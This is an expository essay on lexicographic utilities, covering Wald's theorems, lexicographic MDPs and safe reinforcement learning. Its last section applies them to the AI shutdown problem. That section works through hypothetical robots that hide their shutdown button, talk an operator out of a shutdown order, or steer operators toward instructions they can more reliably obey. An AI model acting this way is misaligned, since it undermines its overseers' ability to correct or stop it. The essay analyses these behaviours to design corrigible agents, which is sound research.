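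De Finetti obtained real numbers because he also required every gamble to have a fair price, a real sum that the agent considers as good as the gamble. For an agent with ranked beliefs, the ticket on an edge has no fair price, since it is worth more than nothing but less than any positive sum. The Archimedean property therefore comes from requiring fair prices and is not needed to protect the agent against loss.

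The theorem has two limits as a defence of strict priorities. An agent might accept each exchange separately but refuse the whole package, so the test assumes something close to independence. The theorem also represents utility in each state as a single real number, so it applies to ranked beliefs but not directly to an agent who ranks survival above money. The defence of that agent has to rely on the argument from decision trees.

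### Undominated rules and the priors behind them

Abraham Wald's complete class theorems come closest to what the defenders of coherence arguments wanted. In Wald's theory, a statistician chooses a rule for acting on data without knowing the true state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule weakly dominates it in expected loss. It is Bayes if it minimizes average expected loss under some prior, a probability distribution over the states. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) that Wald proved every admissible rule is Bayes, but only under strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. Conversely, a Bayes rule may be inadmissible if its prior gives some state zero probability.

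When there are finitely many states and the available policies are the mixtures of some finite set of policies, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under a prior that gives every state positive probability. Discussions of coherence sometimes omit these conditions, but the result can fail on curved menus. Suppose that setting the earlier dial to x, between 0 and ½, now yields a utility of 1 − x² in state 1 and x in state 2. The agent also has a wasteful option that yields 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2.

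Setting the dial to zero yields (1, 0), and nothing dominates it, because every other setting yields less in state 1. But if state 2 has any positive probability, turning the dial up slightly raises expected utility, just as it did under every finite weight. Zero therefore maximizes expected utility only under a prior that makes state 1 certain, and under that prior the wasteful option does equally well. An LPS can rule out the wasteful option. Its first distribution makes state 1 certain, which leaves zero, the wasteful option and mixtures of the two tied. Its second gives each state probability ½, which breaks the tie in favor of zero.

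*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves that this always works with finitely many dimensions. In the paper each dimension is a person's utility, but the mathematics is the same if each dimension is the utility in one state. In a closed and convex set of possibilities, a point is undominated if and only if it survives some finite sequence of maximizations. Each round keeps the points that maximize a weighted sum among those left by the previous round. The weights are never negative, and in the last round they are all positive. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are dimensions. When the weights in each round are rescaled to sum to 1, the sequence is an LPS in which every state has positive probability at the last level.

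Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that every undominated point is a limit of points that are optimal for positive weights. In three or more dimensions, however, some of these limits are dominated, as Che and colleagues illustrate with a tilted cone. Taking limits of ordinary priors is therefore less exact than using a ranked list of priors, which selects all the undominated points and no others. The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), adds a characterization that uses a single set of positive weights, some of which may be infinitesimal. It also shows that the standard axioms for weighted utilitarianism yield the corresponding social ranking when a weaker condition replaces continuity.

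Duanmu and colleagues cover infinitely many states and need none of Wald's assumptions about compactness or continuity. Informally, they show that a rule is admissible if and only if it is optimal, among all the ordinary rules, under a prior that gives every state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. So an agent that avoids dominated options in a single decision must act as if it maximized an expected utility, but the probabilities need not be real numbers. The agent also doesn't have to use the same prior in its next decision, so a theorem about single decisions cannot show that it acts as if it maximized one expected utility across all of them.

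## Can strict priorities guide decisions made step by step?

The proof that a lexicographic agent never follows a dominated plan covers finite decision trees, where the agent can work backwards from the end. A delivery robot may have to keep choosing with no fixed end, and a tree of everything that could happen to it would be too large to draw. Engineers model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, each with its available actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and of a numerical reward, regardless of earlier history.

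A policy specifies how the agent acts. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomizes. The agent usually aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite. The value of an action is the expected sum if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, a stationary policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always picks actions with the highest value. The agent therefore doesn't need memory or randomization to act optimally.

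### From preferences to reward vectors

Shakerinava and colleagues ask which preferences lead to rewards of this kind when the Archimedean axiom fails. Their outcomes are finite sequences of events, and e·τ stands for event e followed by sequence τ. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and an axiom called memorylessness. Memorylessness requires that putting the same event e in front of every sequence doesn't change the agent's ranking of lotteries over sequences, unless e is terminal. Nothing after a terminal event matters, so in that case all the lotteries become equally good.

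According to the theorem, the agent's utility vector u, set to zero for the empty sequence, satisfies

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, one for each level. Γ(e) is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, or the zero matrix if e is terminal. With one level, Γ(e) is an ordinary discount factor, except that it may vary from event to event. With several levels, each diagonal entry discounts one level, and the entries below the diagonal let future utility at a higher level affect present utility at a lower one.

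The proof relies on the uniqueness clause of Hausner's theorem. If e leaves the ranking of what follows unchanged, then u(e·τ) and u(τ) are two utility functions for the same preferences. The theorem then implies that u(e·τ) = Γ(e)u(τ) + r(e), where Γ(e) is a lower triangular matrix and r(e) is a vector that doesn't depend on τ. Under a stronger axiom about trade-offs over time, the matrix reduces to one fixed discount factor for all levels.

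### Two levels from one unsafe outcome

The Safety First axiom ranks any lottery with some chance of a particular unsafe outcome below every safe lottery. Together with independence, it implies that a higher probability of safety is always better. If the Archimedean axiom still holds among safe lotteries, utility needs exactly two levels. The unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome with ordinary utility v has utility (0, v). A lottery that is safe with probability α, and has expected utility v if safe, has the expected utility vector (α − 1, αv).

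For sequences of events, a non-terminal event e changes the two levels as follows:

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ).

Level 1 has no discount, because a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is 1 if the rest of the sequence is safe and 0 if it ends in disaster. Multiplying by this factor cancels any reward the agent collected before a disaster, since the unsafe outcome has the same utility whatever came before it.

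For example, suppose a delivery robot at a harbour has four ways to reach the far shore:

| Crossing | Risk of accident | Reward on arrival | Utility vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ferry | 1% | 1 | (−0.01, 0.99) |
| Fast ferry | 1% | 3 | (−0.01, 2.97) |
| Causeway | 2% | 5 | (−0.02, 4.90) |
| Bridge | 3% | 9 | (−0.03, 8.73) |

The ferries tie at level 1, and the robot takes the fast one because it is better at level 2. If the robot starts in a village, it takes a safe road to the harbour and gets a reward of 1. Without discounting, the level-2 value of the whole trip is 0.99 × 1 + 2.97 = 3.96, so its vector is (−0.01, 3.96). If the robot starts at a quarry, it must take a mountain track that has a 2% risk of an accident and otherwise gives the same reward. That trip's vector is 0.02 × (−1, 0) + 0.98 × (−0.01, 3.96), or about (−0.030, 3.88). Wherever the robot starts, the fast ferry is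 the best choice at the harbour.

### One policy for every starting point

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite MDP with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided every diagonal discount is below 1. The optimal stationary policies are those that always choose actions with the lexicographically highest value.

The proof takes one level at a time. Level 1 alone is an ordinary MDP, so a policy is optimal at level 1 from every state exactly when it chooses only among the best level-1 actions. Removing all other actions leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy has the same level-1 value. Level 1 therefore contributes a fixed amount to level 2 through the matrix, and adding that amount to the level-2 reward makes level 2 an ordinary MDP too. The same step works for each later level.

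Constrained MDPs, the more common way to handle safety, lack this property. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the robot may take a total risk of at most 3%. If it starts from the village, it can take the bridge and stay within the limit. If it starts from the quarry, it has already taken most of the allowed risk on the track, so it must take the fast ferry about 99% of the time. The right action at the harbour therefore depends on where the trip began, and no single stationary policy is optimal from both starting points.

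The robot may also have to randomize. If it starts at the harbour with a risk limit of 2%, the best deterministic choice is the causeway, with an expected reward of 4.90. Tossing a fair coin between the fast ferry and the bridge also gives a 2% risk, but an expected reward of 5.85.

Like the earlier limit on the risk of death from a job, this constraint violates independence. Shakerinava and colleagues, citing *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), explain the contrast by noting that constrained problems violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic problems violate only continuity. They also report that, in decision trees, a slightly weaker form of independence guarantees a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting point.

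### Constraints, penalties and priorities on one menu

The other common approach is to penalize risk, so that the robot maximizes expected reward minus λ times the risk, for some fixed number λ. Among the four crossings, it takes the bridge if λ is below 288 and the fast ferry if λ is above 288. No value of λ makes it choose the causeway, because a mixture of the fast ferry and the bridge has the same risk and more reward.

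The lexicographic robot takes the fast ferry without needing a λ or a limit. A robot with a large penalty makes the same choice, as the weight bound implies for a fixed menu. A constraint also gives this choice if the limit is exactly 1%. A lower limit rules out every crossing, so the constrained problem has no solution. The lexicographic robot still has a best option, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how much safety is possible.

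Shakerinava and colleagues make the same comparison with a path to a target, where the shortest route passes through an unsafe region. The aims are to minimize risk, measured as the fraction of the path inside that region, and the path's length. In their illustration, the lexicographic path goes around the region, while the penalized path cuts through part of it. A constraint on risk can produce either path, depending on the limit. A limit of zero produces the lexicographic path here because a completely safe route exists.

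These advantages are smaller in a known, unchanging environment. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so some finite penalty ranks them all in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may then suffice, and that aims that can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

### Two gaps in the theorems

As stated in the preprint, the recursion theorem implies that finitely many levels are enough. Hausner's theorem guarantees this only for finitely many outcomes, but there are infinitely many sequences of events. Ranking lotteries by the first probability on which they differ is a counterexample, because it needs infinitely many levels. Suppose the only event is a day of waiting, so sequences differ only in length. The agent compares two lotteries by the probability each gives to the shortest sequence, then the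 next shortest, and so on until the probabilities differ. Adding a day to every sequence moves this first difference one place later but does not change which lottery the agent prefers, so the preferences are memoryless.

Even with infinitely many levels, the recursion would fail for this agent. Cutting the wait from one day to none is infinitely more important to the agent than cutting it from two days to one. Adding a day to both waits turns the first improvement into the second, which moves it to a lower level. A matrix with positive diagonal entries can't do this because it keeps every improvement at its original level.

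Assuming a finite number of levels, for instance through Nakamura's condition, closes the gap and makes the original proof work. The gap does not affect the Safety First result, which gets its two levels from continuity among safe lotteries, or the theorem about optimal policies, which starts from a given list of reward functions. The version with one fixed discount factor is also unaffected if there are finitely many kinds of event, because every utility vector is then a combination of finitely many reward vectors.

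The other gap is that the theorem about optimal policies does not cover the Safety First model. The theorem requires every diagonal discount to be below 1, but the model's discount at the safety level is exactly 1. Without this requirement, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose level 1 is the undiscounted probability that a robot eventually delivers a parcel, and level 2 gives a discounted reward for each day the robot waits. Waiting one more day never lowers the best achievable chance of delivery, so waiting is always among the best actions at level 1. But a robot that always waits never delivers, and delivering on any given day is worse than delivering a day later, so no policy is best.

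Unlike with reaching a goal, the theorem's conclusion still holds for avoiding a disaster if the level-2 rewards have a discount factor below 1. Each state has a lowest achievable probability of disaster, which is 1 once disaster has happened. A robot that always chooses among the safest actions keeps the average of this probability constant over time. The probability that disaster has happened by any given date cannot exceed that average, so the robot achieves the lowest possible risk however long it runs. Level 2 is then an ordinary discounted problem, as in the original proof.

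Discounting safety slightly would make the theorem apply directly, but it would also change the priority. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2% risk of disaster 100 steps from now counts for about as much as a 0.73% risk now. The robot would choose this later risk over an immediate 1% risk, although it would be twice as likely to end in disaster. Some learning methods discount safety in this way. *LexiSafe*, for example, minimizes a discounted sum of safety costs.

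### Planning with slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) turned the level-by-level idea into a planning algorithm in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. They considered a strict order too rigid because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving, so they gave each level i a slack δᵢ, the most the agent may lose at that level to do better at lower ones.

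The algorithm divides the allowance among individual decisions. At each step, it keeps every action whose value is within (1 − γ)δᵢ of the best. If the agent loses that much at every step forever, the discounted losses add up to δᵢ, so the total never exceeds the allowance. Because the rule guards against this worst case, it can be very cautious. With γ = 0.99 and an allowance of 10 seconds, each decision may lose only a tenth of a second, so the rule forbids a five-second detour even if the agent would take only one. Wray and colleagues note that planners can relax the rule in practice. The algorithm avoids preference cycles by measuring slack from the best available action.

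The order of the levels can also vary with the state. In tests on road maps of ten American cities, a car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Travel time came first when the driver was attentive, with 10 seconds of slack, and avoiding manual driving came first when the driver was tired. In Boston, for example, the policy took a direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer route that allowed self-driving when the driver was tired. For New York, with 3,608 states, lexicographic planning took about 4.5 hours, compared with 4 hours for a weighted sum, and a graphics processor cut the lexicographic time to under 9 minutes. For Austin, lexicographic planning took more than four times as long as the weighted sum.

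Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum sometimes cannot reproduce their algorithm's policy. In their example, one pair of states requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first aim and another pair requires exactly 2/3. The example reverses the order of the aims from state to state, so it does not contradict the weight bound. An agent whose priorities change like this has no single ranking of plans. The algorithm's policy is instead a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states with the same priorities acts as a player, and the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only under an assumption about how the groups affect each other.

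*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) extends the method to aims that are not sums of rewards. Its top level is the largest single cost along a route. This aim violates memorylessness because, after a cost of 5, whether the largest later cost is 3 or 4 makes no difference, but whether it is 6 or 7 does. The algorithm therefore adds the largest cost so far to the state. It can then solve one level at a time, keeping only actions that are within a small slack of the best at each higher level.

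*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that solving the levels in turn takes a lot of computation, because each level adds a constraint to the next problem.

### Learning a strict priority by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities or rewards in advance and must learn a policy from experience. Researchers proposed a lexicographic method in 1998 but did not prove that it converges. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) generalized that method and supplied proofs.

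One family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues estimates the value of every action separately for each level. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose level-1 estimates are within a tolerance τ of the best, then does the same at level 2 with those that remain, and so on. The tolerance is needed because estimates from experience almost never tie exactly. For finite MDPs, the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. This presumably means the smallest nonzero gap, since otherwise the condition would exclude exact ties and the lower levels would never matter. Skalse and colleagues concede that the condition is strong, since in general nobody can know the gap beforehand.

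Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ, the eventual loss at each of the first two levels is at most τ/(1 − γ). This may be a weak guarantee for safety. If level 1 is the probability of safety, a tolerance of 0.001 with γ = 0.99 allows a total loss of up to 0.1. If safety is not discounted, as Safety First requires, the formula gives no limit. Wray and colleagues' theorem on slack uses the same sum of small losses, but it fixes the total and derives the loss allowed at each step.

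Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves level 1, then improves level 2 while keeping level 1 close to the value it reached, and continues down the list. It can work on all the levels at once by adjusting them at different speeds. These algorithms inherit the guarantees of the single-reward methods they build on. In some cases, those guarantees cover only local optima, which are policies that no small change would improve.

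In the tests, the algorithms had to minimize a safety cost first and maximize reward second. Their results varied with the task:

- In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay inside a safe region, most methods learned fairly safe policies. The value-based lexicographic method earned the most reward of these, while the two policy-based ones reduced cost further and earned less.
- In a grid with unsafe squares and a 10% chance of a random move at each step, the value-based method was the safest and earned no reward. The policy-based ones matched most rival methods on safety and earned the most reward.
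- At a busy road intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but still learned to reach its destination more often.

The grid result looks like the crowding-out problem, although a learning failure could produce the same numbers. Skalse and colleagues say that at the intersection their algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimizing the second aim when the first is too difficult. That description is generous when the first aim is safety, because the cars became better at their task without becoming any safer. The guarantees also cover only the final policy, so they don't limit how many accidents the agent may cause while it learns.

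Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study methods in which a higher aim stops mattering once it reaches a threshold. They report that earlier methods lacked guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. The usual step-by-step equation for values does not apply to these problems. With a threshold, as with the robot's risk limit, the best action depends on how much of the allowance the agent has already used.

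Qiu, Wang and Yang (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, avoid tuning thresholds by restricting the direction of each update. The algorithm picks a random number N and considers only the top N aims. It then changes the policy in a direction that, for small enough steps, makes none of them worse. When N is 1, it can improve the top aim no matter how much this worsens the others. *LPPG-RL* acknowledges that in practice the process usually settles at a local stationary point, even when the agent's policy network could represent the true optimum.

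Guarantees about the speed of learning are recent. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gives the first multi-reward algorithm with a proven limit on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning. The algorithm assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the situation. According to *LexiSafe*, the amount of experience it needs grows at most roughly as d²T⁴/ε², where d is the number of features, T the length of an episode and ε the permitted error. By that formula, episodes twice as long could require sixteen times as much experience.

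*LexiSafe* learns from recorded data, so the agent causes no accidents during training. It first trains a policy to minimize safety costs and then retrains the same policy to maximize reward, staying close to the recorded behaviour in both stages. It also proves bounds on how much data is required, and reports fewer safety violations and better performance than constrained methods on a standard set of robotics and driving tasks. However, the second stage only has to keep the expected safety cost within a budget κ, and a multiplier raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds that budget. If κ is above the lowest achievable cost, the agent may give up some safety for reward, up to the budget, as in a constrained MDP.

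## Can a strict priority make an AI system accept shutdown?

The delivery robot in the previous section put avoiding accidents above reward. Some researchers want to put obedience at level 1 instead, so that a system shuts down on request however much its task is worth. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
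2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

### Why a useful agent cares about the button

Suppose a robot assigns utility 10 to delivering a parcel and 2 to shutting down on the way with the parcel locked inside. The chance that someone will press its shutdown button is 50% if the robot leaves the button alone, 10% if it hides the button and 90% if it draws attention to it. Its expected utility is 6 if it does nothing, 9.2 if it hides the button and 2.8 if it draws attention to it, so it hides the button. Thornley's First Theorem generalizes this result to show that agents with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome they prefer.

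An indifferent agent would do neither. But by the Second Theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Suppose the robot is indifferent between shutting down and delivering the parcel late, and prefers delivering it on time to delivering it late. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must prefer delivering on time to shutting down. It could be indifferent to the button in every case only if it did not care how well it did its job. By the Third Theorem, a more patient agent will give up more now to control the button later.

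Dropping the Archimedean axiom does not avoid the First Theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's conditions, which include transitivity, backward induction and the principle that a higher chance of a better lottery is better. They do not include the Archimedean axiom, and a lexicographic agent can satisfy them all. When such an agent prefers to keep running, even if only at level 2, it will hide the shutdown button whenever its options tie at level 1, so a solution has to change the agent's preferences.

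One way to make an AI system accept shutdown is to give up the requirement that its preferences be complete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much, because in a game where it could collect more coins by running longer, it would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however many coins the long one offered.

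Thorstad favours preferences that depend on whether someone has asked the agent to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk, but prefer to drop it when its owner says so. An agent that respects requests can likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Such preferences violate another condition of the First Theorem, that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm, which may be reason enough to stop for an agent that cares about the harm.

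### Obedience at level 1

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds a preference of this kind into a two-level utility. An option is a pair (a, x), where a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on, and x is what it does about its task. The human's instruction, a\*, is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "stay on". The robot must never block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one that the human has not. Its preferences about the task must also be independent of its preferences about shutting down.

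Independence implies that utility is a sum, v(a) + w(x). Let d be the largest possible difference in task utility w. For the robot never to block a shutdown, v(1) must exceed v(0) + d, and for it never to cause one, v(0) must exceed v(1) + d. No fixed utility for shutting down can satisfy both requirements.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore make v depend on the instruction. The robot gets a bonus γ, larger than d, whenever a equals a\*. In the parcel example, task utilities run from 0 to 10, so a bonus of 11 is enough for one parcel. But if the robot is carrying three, staying on to deliver them is worth 30, while shutting down with all three locked inside is worth 11 + 6 = 17, so the robot blocks the shutdown. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would give every obedient option the same infinite utility, so the robot could not choose between good and bad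 work.

Their solution is to put obedience on its own level. The utility is (1, w(x)) if a = a\* and (0, w(x)) otherwise, compared lexicographically:

| Option | Instruction: "shut down" | Instruction: "stay on" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction, with the parcel locked inside | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Stay on and deliver the parcel | (0, 10) | (1, 10) |
| Shut down, leaving the parcel on the pavement | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

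If the instruction is "shut down", delivering the parcel ranks below the other two options at level 1, despite its high task utility. Those two tie at level 1, so the robot keeps the parcel locked inside, which has a task utility of 2 rather than 0. If the instruction is "stay on", the first two options tie at level 1 and the robot delivers the parcel. Multiplying every task utility by a million would change neither choice.

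In this model the robot either obeys or doesn't, so the smallest difference at level 1 is 1. If the total value of all tasks has a known limit, the weight bound implies that a finite γ gives the same choices as a strict priority. The case for non-Archimedean utilities here therefore depends on the total having no known limit.

### What the robot can learn from people's choices

Robots often learn utilities from data in which people choose between options. Benavoli and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. If the data leave out the shutdown instruction and people usually chose shutdown, the robot learns that shutdown is good and will cause it without being asked. If the data leave out the instruction and people usually chose to keep the robot on, it learns to block shutdown. If the data include the instruction but contain too few examples, the robot may obey during some tasks and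 not others.

They recommend building the preference for obedience into the robot and letting it learn only the task utility. Another reason to do so is that the robot could not determine from any finite record of choices whether its designers wanted a strict priority or just a large γ.

The robot may also let the human decide. Earlier in the paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people sometimes choose wrongly, a robot has reason to defer to them only if it is uncertain about what they want. They also apply this result to level 2.

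### Influencing the instruction

In the model, the instruction is fixed, but a real robot may be able to influence it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the operator will say "shut down", and the robot will obey either way. Its level 1 utility is then 1 whatever the operator says, so its choice depends on level 2. Its expected utility there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, but 10 if it talks the operator out of a shutdown, so it will do that if it can. It never disobeys, but it prevents the shutdown order, which is the behaviour that Thornley's second condition is meant to exclude.

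The opposite can happen if the robot may fail to obey and level 1 is the probability that it obeys. Suppose the robot can always shut down on request, but its battery might fail after an instruction to stay on. It is then more likely to obey "shut down" than "stay on", so it will try to get the operator to give the shutdown instruction, regardless of the effect on the parcels.

A strict priority for obedience also makes the robot neglect its task when obedience is uncertain, just as a strict priority for survival does. If the robot has a 99.999% chance of staying on while it makes deliveries and a 99.9999% chance beside its charger, an instruction to stay on will keep it at the charger all day. After an instruction to shut down, it would destroy its cargo to make room for a second cut-off switch if that raised the probability of shutdown by even one in a billion.

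Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which might stop a robot from fetching a coffee by car. They reply that a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and designers can plan for its consequences. Pilots can switch off an autopilot because they are there to take over, and other systems need similar arrangements to reach a safe state. Such planning is a good answer to worries about what happens after a shutdown, but it does not stop the robot from sacrificing its task to make obedience slightly more certain.

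Designers could instead score what the robot chooses, whether or not it succeeds. Sending the stop signal would then count as full obedience even if the motor kept running. Ties at level 1 would be common again, so the task would matter. But level 1 would no longer give the robot any reason to keep its off switch working, so designers would have to make that a separate aim.

### Five aims and finite weights

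Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach. An assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. It has five aims:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
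3. Truthfulness: 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, measured by changes in a set of auxiliary goals.
5. The task, with a utility between −B and B.

Truthfulness prevents the assistant from lying to get the reply it wants. But among true messages with no side effects, it still picks the one that affects the human's reply in the best way for the task, so it can influence the human by choosing what to mention.

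Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximizes a weighted sum with finite weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c has to be the smallest nonzero penalty for side effects.

For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. These weights do not rank the aims strictly. A lie lowers the total by 44 points, because truthfulness falls from 1 to −1, while losing the off switch completely lowers it by only 23. An assistant forced to choose would give up the switch to avoid a lie. This choice never arises in the one-round game, where the assistant can wait and tell the truth at the same time. The formal definition also counts every state that follows a human's "off" reply as a shutdown, so the switch always works and the second aim has no effect.

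### What Nayebi proves

Nayebi proves that, for one round with exactly specified aims, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and then does the task as well as it can. The proof depends on the weight conditions and the limit B on task utility.

Obedience does not guarantee a good result. If acting has utility −2, shutting down has utility −1, and the human approves everything, an obedient assistant does harm. Nayebi guarantees nonnegative expected task utility by also assuming that the human switches the assistant off whenever that has higher expected utility, and that shutting down at the start has nonnegative expected utility.

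If the assistant learns its aims, the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes side effects is at most C(e + 4m), where e is the shortfall in its planning, m is the largest error in its learned weighted sum, and C depends on the margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions. For the weights above, C is about 11. With perfect planning (e = 0) and m at most 0.001 on a scale of more than 100 points, the bound is about 4.4%.

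The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. The margins must also exceed 2Rγ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor and R is a bound on the reward in one round. Larger weights can meet this condition only if γ is below one third, and the threshold is lower if c is less than 1. At γ = 0.99, the margins would have to exceed 198R, but none can be more than 2R. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger. The failure bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.3, ten rounds multiply it by more than 70,000.

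Nayebi also shows that no scalar reward can meet all the shutdown conditions in every environment where an agent can replace its own reward with a larger constant. The weighted sum is a scalar reward, so it would fail there. The weighted sum's guarantees apply to games that do not model this kind of tampering.

### Mistakes at the top level

Under a strict priority, the task can never outweigh obedience, even when the system has misunderstood an instruction. Suppose an operator tells a delivery robot, "The front entrance is shut down, so use the back." If the robot takes this as an order to shut down, it stops, even if the parcel contains urgently needed medicine.

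If the robot is unsure what the operator meant and gives probability q to "shut down", its chance of obeying is q if it stops and 1 − q if it continues. With this chance at level 1, it stops whenever q is above one half, even at 0.51. With a finite bonus γ for obedience, it would continue if that raised task utility by more than γ(2q − 1). For a bonus of 1,000 and q = 0.51, that is only 20, so the medicine could be enough to make it continue. But with the same bonus, the robot would also disobey an order it understood perfectly if that raised task utility by more than 1,000.

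A robot with a strict priority will put asking for clarification before any work, just as the investor will pay any price to learn more about the risk of ruin.

If the robot learns level 1 from data, small errors will also break ties between equally obedient options, so the task will not affect its choice. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by assuming that errors affect only level 2. They argue that shutdown preferences are simple enough for people to state correctly even when they make mistakes about tasks. This assumption is plausible for the person giving the order, but it does not cover a robot that misunderstands the order.

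Nayebi's answer is the bound on failures. The abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but the theorems assume that the error is small in every possible history. That condition is much stronger, because an average error can be tiny even if the assistant is badly wrong in rare situations, and orders to shut down may be rare. Larger weights do not solve the problem, because they multiply the errors along with the aims. Nayebi regards what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization. But because deference has the largest weight, an error in measuring it distorts the total more than an equal error in measuring any other aim.
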